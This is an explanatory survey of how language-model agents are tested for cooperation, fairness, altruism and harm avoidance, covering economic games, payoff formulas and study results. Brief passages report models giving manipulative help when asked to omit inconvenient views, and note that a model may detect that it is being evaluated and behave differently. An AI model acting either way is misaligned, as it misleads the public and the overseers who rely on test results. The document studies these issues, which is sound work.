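# Testing whether language-model agents cooperate, share and avoid harm: the benchmarks and their limits

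## What prosocial behaviour means and what a test of it consists of

Prosocial behaviour is voluntary action meant to benefit other people or a group, such as helping, sharing, cooperating or sparing others harm. Psychologists, economists and biologists have long studied it in humans and animals, and computer scientists have more recently begun to test it in language-model agents. An agent here is a language model, together with its prompt, memory and any tools, that makes decisions in an environment. Researchers place agents in economic games, simulations of shared resources, written scenarios and group tasks, and record how they treat the others involved.

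Testing prosocial behaviour now matters in practice because agents act for different people in the same places. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, look for cheaper internet contracts, start refund requests once the user approves and help rearrange volunteers' shifts, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Subscribers in the United States can also let ChatGPT complete purchases with their approval, Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*. Each of these tasks involves someone besides the user, such as a seller or another volunteer. In two trials at the AI company Anthropic, agents represented both sides of a deal. Employees' agents posted listings, made counteroffers and closed sales in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, and they haggled over second-hand books in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026). The company has since been consulting law firms about how to defend a client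 without crushing the other side, Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. Agents are also taking on more work in shared codebases and markets. Very little is known about how they behave there, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

### Cooperation, fairness, altruism and harm avoidance

Researchers disagree about what makes an act prosocial, and many don't define the term. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, found definitions in only 70 of 273 articles on the two subjects in four psychology journals. Nearly all the definitions concern the welfare of others, but they differ on which acts count. Some researchers require only an intention to help, so a private prayer for a sick friend counts whether or not the friend recovers. Others judge an act by its consequences, which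 excludes the prayer but includes flattering a boss to get a promotion, if the boss feels better for it. Still others go by what a society approves of, which can include militant acts that harm outsiders.

This disagreement matters more for a language model than for a person. Nobody can observe a model's intentions, and the reasons it writes down may not be what produced its choice. Most tests therefore record choices or consequences, even when their designers define prosocial behaviour by intention. Pfattheicher and colleagues advise against this mismatch, saying that a test must measure intentions if the definition depends on them.

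The word "voluntary" is also hard to apply to agents, because they almost always work under somebody's instructions. *Prosocial Involvement as a Positive Youth Development Construct*, a review of the concept in research on young people, excludes acts done under duress or out of professional obligation. If an operator tells an agent to cooperate and it does, the test shows that the agent obeys, but not whether it would have cooperated without being told.

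Four kinds of prosocial behaviour come up again and again in the tests:

- Cooperation is joint action that leaves everyone involved better off, as when two neighbours clear a shared driveway together.
- Fairness concerns how people divide benefits and burdens, as when flatmates set each person's rent by the size of the room.
- Altruism is help that costs the helper something, such as giving blood to a stranger.
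- Harm avoidance means holding back from an act that would hurt others, as when a cyclist gets off and walks through a crowd.

*Do They Know What They Are Doing?*, a biology paper on ants that rescue trapped nestmates, makes the same distinction between cooperation, which benefits both the actor and the recipient, and altruism, which leaves the actor worse off or at serious risk.

An agent can show one of the four without the others. Two shops that fix their prices, for example, cooperate with each other but harm their customers. Pfattheicher and colleagues warn that findings about one kind of prosocial act, such as donating to charity, do not necessarily apply to another, such as helping a friend. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) raises the related objection that earlier game studies of language models mainly measured cooperation, mostly in pairs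 or small groups. A high score in such a game is weak evidence of altruism.

### Being able to cooperate and tending to cooperate

An agent may fail to cooperate because it lacks the ability or because it lacks the tendency. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists capabilities such as understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that hold, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. It also warns that some of these capabilities are close to coercion and can be used to exclude people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats propensities separately, calling them cooperative dispositions, and gives vengefulness and a bias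 towards seeing every gain as someone else's loss as examples of dispositions to reduce.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests separately whether agents can do the work and whether they share information. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play for 20 rounds. Each has two tasks open at any time, and each task needs four pieces of information, many of which other agents hold. Sending a piece carries no penalty, and the sender keeps it. The experimenters told all ten to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system, then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request truthfully, so that the agents only had to ask and to submit finished work, OpenAI's o3 completed 94.9% as many tasks as a scripted policy of perfect play. When the program made the requests and the agents had to decide whether to send the information,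 o3 mostly did not send it, and the figure was 15.2%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern. It reached 86.4% when its only job was to share, but 25.6% when its only job was to ask and submit. In the ordinary game it completed 30.5% of the possible tasks, and someone who saw only that figure might have attributed it to unwillingness.

The separation is imperfect. The model o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, answered 94.6% of requests in the ordinary game and completed about half the possible tasks, but it answered only 17.2% when the program made the requests. The program sends a request every round to every listed holder of a missing piece, so some of the drop may come from the changed pattern of requests rather than a settled reluctance to share.

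*Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) also treats refusal as a separate property. Its test uses pairs of prompts about civic disputes, where the same skill that helps people deliberate can also produce a false consensus. A model may refuse an open request to manipulate the public but comply with a subtle one, such as a request to leave out an inconvenient view. In its test of seven models, subtle pressure to omit things increased manipulative help almost uniformly. A test with only blatant requests would have measured refusal and missed this effect.

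More cooperation is not always better. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, arguing that few people would deploy an agent that others can exploit at will.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research takes its terms from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows their payoffs, numbers representing how good each outcome is for a player, with the row player's payoff first.

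| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the one-shot version of the game in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cooperating always lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Recent models defected throughout this version.

A player's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is the best response either way, so cooperation is a dominated action, one that earns the player less than another action whatever the others do. Formally, action *a* strictly dominates action *a′* for player *i* if *u*ᵢ(*a*, *a*₋ᵢ) > *u*ᵢ(*a′*, *a*₋ᵢ) for every combination *a*₋ᵢ of the other players' actions,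 where *u*ᵢ is the player's payoff. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 2*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Defecting earns exactly 1 more for any *p*, so trust in the partner cannot justify cooperating in terms of the player's own payoff.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only one in this game is mutual defection, where each player earns 1 and would earn 0 by switching. A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since both players would earn more by cooperating. Mutual cooperation is, and so are the two outcomes where only one player defects, because any other outcome would leave the defector with less. Pareto optimality is therefore a weak standard, and researchers who want a stricter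 one often use the group optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff. Here that is mutual cooperation, with a total of 4, compared with 3 when one player defects and 2 when both do.

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all of them do so. The information game of Yadav and colleagues is not a social dilemma, because the sender gains nothing by withholding a piece of information. This makes o3's low score more striking than a defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish player has a reason to defect.

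All of this assumes that players care only about their own payoff. If an agent is instead told to maximise the total for both players, cooperation becomes the dominant action even though the payoff table is the same. Cooperating now yields a total of 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the partner defects.

### The six parts of a test

Any test of prosocial behaviour has six parts: the instruction, the situation, the partners, the time span, the measure and the standard of comparison. The table compares the experiment by Yadav and colleagues with the first study in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Zhou, Wang and colleagues object that earlier tests are one-shot and confined to money.

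| Part | Yadav and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, first study |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Agents trade information to finish tasks | Six everyday scenarios, among them donating, volunteering and recycling |
| Instruction | Maximise the whole system's revenue; cooperate | A neutral prompt, with a personal profile to play |
| Partners | Nine copies of the same model | None who act |
| Time span | 20 rounds | One answer per scenario |
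| Measure | Tasks the group completes | Stated willingness on a 7-point scale |
| Standard | Perfect play, about 204 tasks | 54 people given the same scenarios |

Both studies concern prosocial behaviour but have almost nothing else in common, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without contradiction.

The choice of partners needs particular care. In self-play, copies of the same model fill every position, as in Yadav and colleagues' experiment. In a mixed group, different models act together, or models act alongside scripted players. Self-play is easy to run and interpret. It is also a plausible scenario, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that agents may often meet others built on the same chatbot. But a generous model that meets only its own copies never faces a partner that would take advantage of it, and its score reflects its partners' generosity as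 much as its own.

The measure may be a choice (cooperate or defect), a stated intention, a group outcome or a judge's rating. Stated intention is the furthest from actual behaviour, because an agent can rate its willingness to volunteer at 6 out of 7 without having to do anything. A group outcome is closer, but it depends on skill as well as willingness, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash showed. For ratings, researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output and can make errors of its own. *Capability Is Not Propensity* relies on such a judge.

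Researchers compare agents' behaviour with a standard, which may be human data, an equilibrium, the group optimum or a social norm. The choice can change the verdict, since cooperating in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is a mistake by the equilibrium standard but correct by the group optimum. Judgements based on social norms can also differ. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of *taarof*, the Persian ritual of offers and refusals, in which a standard metric rated 84.5% of a model's responses as polite, but only 41.7% were culturally correct.

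Changing one part of a test can reverse the verdict on the same agent. For *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers had models generate strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and matched them against one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 4.6's neutral strategies cooperated at a rate of 1.000 with neutral opponents and 0.287 with aggressive ones. Anyone who saw only one of those figures would have judged the agent either very cooperative or uncooperative. Neither judgement fits, because holding back against an aggressor may be self-protection. Changing the strategy's attitude instead of the opponent's had much the same effect, as Claude's aggressive strategies cooperated at a rate of 0.286 with neutral opponents.

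The instruction may not always matter this much. When Anthropic re-ran the trading floors of *Project Swap* dozens of times with other models and other instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The two results do not conflict, because the situations and measures were different, but they do not establish a general rule about which part of a test matters most.

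### Two kinds of validity

One standard for judging a test is construct validity, the degree to which it measures the quality it is named after. A cooperation game lacks construct validity if the agent is reciting a textbook answer. This is a real concern because the prisoner's dilemma is famous, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* says such games are likely to appear in training data. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models can also react to word order or a comma, in which case the score partly reflects how the prompt is written. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) identifies another source of error in simulated markets, where the environment partly creates the behaviour that researchers later attribute to the agent.

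Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts behaviour outside the test. It can be poor even when the game measures real cooperation, for instance if a model recognises that it is being evaluated and behaves differently. Different checks of a benchmark's validity can also disagree. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared a structural check, of whether a group of benchmarks measures something distinct from general test-taking, with a predictive check, of how well scores forecast other scores. The two checks gave opposite results on the same set of economic benchmarks.

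Critics of single prompts and fixed scenarios object that these tests record how an agent behaves with only one wording, one set of partners and one set of payoffs. If they are right, a cooperative score gives little reason to expect the same agent to treat others well elsewhere, but their objection needs to be checked against the evidence.

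## One-decision games: dividing money and rejecting unfair offers

The simplest tests of prosocial behaviour consist of one decision about money. Economists have run them with people since the early 1980s. The rules fit into a few sentences, so a language model can read almost the same instructions as a human volunteer.

In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum to a responder, who accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In the trust game, an investor sends part of a sum to a banker, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the banker decides how much to return.

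A selfish player, who cares only about their own money, keeps everything as a dictator and returns nothing as a banker. A selfish investor who expects this sends nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. Giving more than these minimums needs another explanation, and some of these decisions have more possible explanations than others.

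| Decision | Possible reasons for exceeding the selfish choice |
|---|---|
| Dictator's gift | Fairness, altruism |
| Proposer's offer | Fairness, altruism, fear of rejection |
| Responder's lowest acceptable offer | Dislike of unfair treatment |
| Investor's transfer | Altruism, hope of profit |
| Banker's return | Fairness, altruism, repaying a favour |

### From prompt to number

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one of the simplest versions of the ultimatum game. Its system prompt, the standing instruction that a model reads before the user's message, is just "Standard ultimatum experiment." The user's message then sets out the rules and requires a single whole number in reply. The share offered is that number divided by the sum at stake.

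Other researchers also ask for reasons. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) had models fill in two fields, a rationale and a share between 0 and 1. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) let eight models answer freely, then had each model convert its own answer into amounts kept and given. The researchers discarded refusals and malformed replies.

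The format varies more for responders. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), the prompt states how many of 100 tokens a proposer has offered, and the model picks "Accept" or "Reject". *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers every unfair offer, from 1 to just under half the pot, and reports the share of offers rejected. With a pot of 10, the unfair offers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a model that rejects the first three has a rejection rate of 75%. Asking a model for the lowest share it would accept is quicker, but the answer is only a stated intention.

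The wording of a prompt can determine the result. Both *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) and the benchmark *BehaviorBench* (2026) tell the banker that "the goal for each player is to earn more", so a banker that returns nothing has followed its instructions. The first paper also tells the investor that the banker can return $0 to $30, although the investor may send up to $100, which would grow to $300. A model that takes this range literally has good reason to send little.

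An investor's transfer is hard to interpret without knowing what the investor expects back. *Social Priors* (2026) gave models $10 to invest and asked, in a separate call, how much they expected back if they sent it all. It also included a version in which the other player could return nothing, so any transfer was a gift. The open model OLMo sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. But it expected slightly less back after prosocial training ($12.60) than after antisocial training ($13.20), so greater trust doesn't explain the larger transfer. Both expectations exceed $10, so a profit-seeking investor who believed them and didn't mind risk would have sent everything.

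### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

To turn choices into preferences, researchers often fit a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players, the utility of player *i* is

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α · max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β · max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0)

where *x*ᵢ is the player's own payoff and *x*ⱼ the other player's. The parameter α measures dislike of being behind, which some researchers call envy, and β measures dislike of being ahead, or guilt. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0.

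Suppose a proposer offers *s* out of 10, with *s* below 5. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − *s*, which puts the responder 10 − 2*s* behind. Accepting is worth *s* − α(10 − 2*s*) to the responder, and rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects any offer below 10α/(1 + 2α), a limit that stays below 5 however large α is. With α = 1, the limit is 10/3, or about 3.3. An offer of 3 is then worth 3 − 4 = −1 to the responder, and an offer of 4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

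A dictator who gives away *s*, up to 5, ends up 10 − 2*s* ahead and has a utility of (10 − *s*) − β(10 − 2*s*). This equals 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*s*, so each unit given changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1. If β exceeds ½, the dictator gives until the split is even. If β is below ½, the dictator gives nothing. For example, an even split is worth 5, while keeping everything is worth 4 when β = 0.6 and 6 when β = 0.4. Past the midpoint, each further unit given lowers the dictator's utility by 1 + 2α, so a dictator who follows this formula never gives more than half. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) also notes that the dictator gives either nothing or half when utility is linear in money.

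### What a single choice reveals about α and β

An even split in the dictator game shows only that β is at least ½, so it does not distinguish a β of 0.6 from a β of 0.95, and it gives no information about α. A gift of 3 out of 10 fits only a β of exactly ½, and a gift of 7 does not fit any values of α and β.

Responders' decisions, by contrast, constrain α but not β. Rejecting an offer of 3 out of 10 implies that α is at least ¾, and accepting 4 implies that it is at most 2. If the responder states its lowest acceptable offer, that offer determines α exactly.

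Proposers' offers are the hardest to interpret, because they also depend on what the proposer expects the responder to accept. A selfish proposer who expects the responder to refuse anything below 4 will offer 4. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates β from the average offer, so its measure of guilt may partly reflect the expectation that low offers will be rejected. The same doubt applies to *LLM economicus?* (2024), an early study that found more guilt and less envy in language models than in people.

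Choices between fixed allocations can separate motives better. In one example from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), the player either takes 600 and leaves the other person 400, or takes 300 and leaves 700. The second option has the same total but makes the player poorer and widens the gap between the two. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a player would choose it only if β exceeded 1.5. A player who does choose it is probably altruistic or has misread the question.

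Cook and colleagues fitted the formula to dictator choices by nine open models, adding a term for random variation. After conversion from logarithms and into Fehr and Schmidt's notation, β was between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine. Averages for people were below 0.5 for both parameters. Taken literally, a β above 1 means that a player would throw away its own money just to be less far ahead. But the behavior behind these estimates is only that most of the models often split the pot evenly, and how large a β this implies depends on how much randomness the fitted formula allows.

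It is also unclear whether preferences measured this way are stable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested this with investments rather than gifts. Twelve models chose between assets with different expected returns and risks, and had to answer with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. Before producing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the probability of choosing candidate *i* is

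*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

where *u* is the score and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. If τ = 1 and there are only two options, a lead of 2 in the score makes the model choose the leading option 88% of the time. A lead of 0.2 makes it do so 55% of the time. A single answer looks the same in both cases, but the scores show how strong the preference is.

All twelve models were risk-averse. They ranked assets consistently and nearly always avoided an asset that was worse in both respects. But the scores could change when Buchanan and Foster moved an option within the list or added a clearly inferior third asset. These changes affected the choice only when a model was nearly indifferent. Buchanan and Foster did not study sharing, but a Fehr–Schmidt dictator with β close to ½ is nearly indifferent between all gifts from 0 to 5. If models share money the way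 they pick investments, reordering the options could move such a dictator from keeping everything to splitting evenly.

### The Chicago ultimatum study

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, tested six models in both roles of the ultimatum game. Proposers stated how much to keep and how much to distribute, and responders stated the lowest share they would accept. The stakes were $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played either for itself or for a person, against either a person or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig generally posed each of the 16 combinations 50 times per role, each time in a new conversation.

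| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

The last column shows α, calculated by applying the Fehr–Schmidt formula to each model's average minimum acceptable offer. Typical estimates of α for people are 0.6 to 1.0, according to *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, and human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average. Llama 3.3 therefore offers roughly as much as people do but accepts amounts that many people would refuse. Mistral's α is so high because the formula gives ever larger values as the minimum acceptable offer approaches half. Several of these models are small or date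 from 2023 and 2024, so the averages may be a poor guide to current systems.

Offers also varied widely around these averages. At a stake of $10, Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of the stake when it played for itself but only about 20% when it advised a person. A human opponent raised the DeepSeek model's offers by 27 percentage points and lowered Gemma's by 24. Four models offered a smaller share as the stake rose. Llama 3.2's offers, for example, fell by 13 points with each tenfold increase. Gemma's rose by 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed.

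Most models gave much the same answer each time when the stake and the types of player stayed the same. These factors and their interactions accounted for 84% to 94% of the variation in the offers of four models, but only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. Fifty repetitions of one version of the question could therefore suggest a stable trait that the model doesn't show in another version. Cook and colleagues found that role had a similar effect in the dictator game, where Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1% as an adviser but gave about 45% as the dictator.

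Offers above half are the most surprising result. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, they make sense only if the proposer expects the responder to refuse an even split. In their written reasons, the models often described rejection as the main danger, and Mistral once recommended offering an AI $9 out of $10. Some reasons were mistaken. For example, some appealed to tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although the game had only one round. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful has made some of them too generous, but they did not test this. They also warn that the written reasons may not explain the offers.

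Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money proposers lost by not making the best possible offer, which is exactly the responder's minimum. They measured the loss as a share of what that offer would have earned. They assumed that people refuse anything below 25% of the pot, and that an AI opponent has the same minimum as the model making the offer. With a pot of 10 and a human responder, the best offer leaves the proposer 7.5. A proposer that offers 5 loses a third of this, and one that offers 2 loses all of it because the responder refuses.

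When they played for themselves against another AI, the models gave up between 8% (GPT-5 mini) and 96% (Llama 3.3) of the best payoff. Against a person, GPT-5 mini gave up 60%. Araujo and Uhlig take such losses as further possible evidence that training has made models too accommodating, but some of the largest losses come from offering too little. When the DeepSeek model advised a person who faced an AI, it gave up 100%. It recommended offers of about 10%, which at every stake were below the minimum it would accept as a responder. GPT-5 mini's offers to people were also mostly too small to pass the assumed 25% limit. The payoff given up is therefore a poor measure of generosity, because offering too little can increase it as much as offering too much.

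### Ma's dictator game with personas

Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024) tested whether models share money as people do when given a human persona. Ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1, each played 10,000 dictator games. For every game, Ma drew a random persona with an age, sex, income, occupation and personality type. The recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards. In some games the dictator could also take money from the recipient. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

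Some models could not do the arithmetic. Their replies had to state both players' final amounts, which were consistent in 96% of GPT-4o's games but only 5% of the smallest Qwen model's. The models' choices clustered at giving nothing and giving half, as the Fehr–Schmidt formula implies for players on either side of β = ½. Human giving is more spread out. About 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything, and the rest give other amounts.

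Ma also checked whether 14 features of the persona and the situation changed giving in the direction found in human studies. The largest Llama model matched people on ten of these features, while GPT-4o matched them on two. Eight of the ten models gave more when the dictator would later meet the stranger receiving the money, which was the human pattern that appeared in the most models. Ma concluded that giving a model a human-like identity is not enough to make it behave like a human.

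Einwiller and colleagues object that persona studies such as Ma's lack a reliable baseline. They asked models to divide money using ten neutral wordings and no personas, and also varied the system prompt, the amount and the currency. Most models usually split evenly, and those that deviated tended to give more than half. The exceptions included Qwen, which was more often selfish, and Gemini, which gave much more when the prompt used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

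### Average human behaviour or a social norm

Ma judged models by their resemblance to people, but the average person may be the wrong standard for an agent. People give away about 28% in dictator games, according to a meta-study that Einwiller and colleagues cite, so an even split is unusually generous by that standard. Matching people in detail can also be undesirable. Ma points out that developers try to remove stereotypes from their models, which may weaken the links between sex or income and giving that count in a model's favor in this comparison.

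*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) instead asked what people consider appropriate when a model acts for someone. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated 11 ways of dividing £10 on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half read that a person had made the division, and the others read that the person had delegated it to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report a shared norm rather than a private opinion.

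Both groups rated the even split highest, but participants rated the model lower than the person for the same division in 8 of the 11 cases. The gap was 0.21 for giving £4 and still 0.20 for giving £5. People therefore seem to apply the same ideal to models but to disapprove more of most divisions when a model makes them.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They considered it about as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so. They also found it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person, but they considered it more appropriate to reject an offer of more than half the money when a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that such offers seem unfair to the person the model represents.

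By this norm, the even splits that Einwiller and colleagues observed are appropriate, and a model that copied the human average of 28% would give too little. Llama 3.2's average offer of 68% would be too high if the money belonged to somebody else. Many dictator prompts leave out whose money it is, so it is unclear whether the norm for delegated decisions applies to them.

The norm is also uncertain. Niszczota and Antoniou surveyed only two Western countries and measured ratings rather than behaviour. They cite an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones, but neither result matches the ratings.

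### The case for and against one-decision games

One-decision games take little computing power. Araujo and Uhlig ran five of their six models on an ordinary laptop. The games are also easy to control, because researchers can change a single word of a prompt while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can compare the results with decades of experiments on people, which they can't do with a newly invented scenario.

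Some evidence also suggests that a dictator game captures more than a narrow response to that game. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of dictator prompts that differed in one word, which made the player either generous or selfish. They recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the two prompts, then added or subtracted that difference while the model played other games. In the trust game, adding it raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the money available, and subtracting it lowered the investment to 2.8%. The intervention barely changed the model's answers to three numerical reasoning puzzles, so it did not simply make every number larger.

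So part of what drives giving in one game also affects other games, at least in this small model. But the amount it gave in one game was a poor guide to the amount it gave in another. Without any intervention, the model gave away 46.4% in the dictator game but invested only 16.4% in the trust game, where it could have got something back.

The main objection to these games is that they have no history and no consequences. A human responder who rejects $3 in a paid experiment loses $3, but a model loses nothing, so its rejection is not a costly punishment in the same sense. The other player often exists only as a sentence in the prompt. In the banker's prompt above, for instance, the investor has hypothetically sent $50, but the model has no past dealings with the investor that could lead it to return a favour or hold a grudge, and it won't face the investor's reaction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences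 and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found that preferences estimated from sets of such isolated choices did not consistently predict play in three social dilemmas.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a model may also be repeating a textbook answer. Cook and colleagues used a dictator game in which the recipient could refuse the offer, but the dictator would then keep the whole pot. Microsoft's Phi 4 offered 40% and explained that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where the proposer loses everything if the offer is refused, but it is irrelevant here, where the dictator loses nothing. The offer looks generous, but the model may have been recalling the answer to the ultimatum game.

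## Repeated games, reputation and contracts

In a one-decision game, a player who treats the other badly never has to deal with them again. But a shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer loses later sales. Researchers recreate this kind of ongoing relationship by having models play the same game many times. A player can then reward a partner who cooperated earlier and punish one who defected, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

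### When repetition makes cooperation pay

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose two players repeat this game, and after every round it continues with probability δ. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or five if δ = 0.8.

Both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good. A player who keeps cooperating expects to earn

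2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least ½. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 10 and defecting is worth 7. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 2.9 and defecting is worth about 3.4.

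The same steps work for other payoffs. If *T* is the lone defector's payoff, *R* the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff from mutual defection, the condition is δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). A smaller temptation (lower *T*) or a harsher punishment (lower *P*) reduces the minimum δ.

Repetition permits cooperation but does not guarantee it. If the partner will defect in every round whatever the agent does, the agent's best response is to defect every time too, so constant defection remains an equilibrium however large δ is.

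Cooperation also breaks down, in theory, when both players know which round is the last. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so selfish players defect then. That leaves no reward for cooperating in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Economists call this backward induction.

### Measuring how a player responds to its partner

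An average cooperation rate does not show what a player responds to, so researchers use more specific measures:

- First-move cooperation is how often a player cooperates before it knows anything about its partner.
- Conditional cooperation is the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated in the previous round, compared with the probability after the partner defected.
- Forgiveness is a return to cooperation after the partner has defected.
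- Exploitation is defecting against a partner who has been cooperating.

The table shows how these ideas apply to four simple strategies. In the last column, the partner defects in the first of ten rounds and cooperates in the other nine.

| Strategy | First move | After the partner cooperates | After the partner defects | Rounds of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 10 |
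| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 9 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate if nobody has ever defected | Defect for good | 1 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | 0 |

Against a partner who always cooperates, the first three strategies all cooperate in every round. Self-play by a cooperative model therefore can't show whether it is forgiving, vengeful or easy to exploit.

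Researchers also define forgiveness differently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measures it as the probability that a player cooperates immediately after its partner defects. Tit-for-tat scores zero on this measure. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, lower the score when a player keeps defecting after its partner has returned to cooperation, and they count tit-for-tat as forgiving.

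### GPT-4 and its successors in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Early experiments found that different models behaved very differently. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and told them the number of rounds in advance. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the partner got none. When a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, scoring 90 points to the partner's 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated throughout, it would have scored 72 and the partner 82.

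GPT-4 mostly stayed unforgiving when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels and the units of payment. It started cooperating again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

Permanent defection is profitable against a partner who never retaliates, but GPT-4 does not seem to have chosen it by calculating its advantage. Akata and colleagues found that it did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the probability of another round. A player who reasoned about future rewards would normally respond to both.

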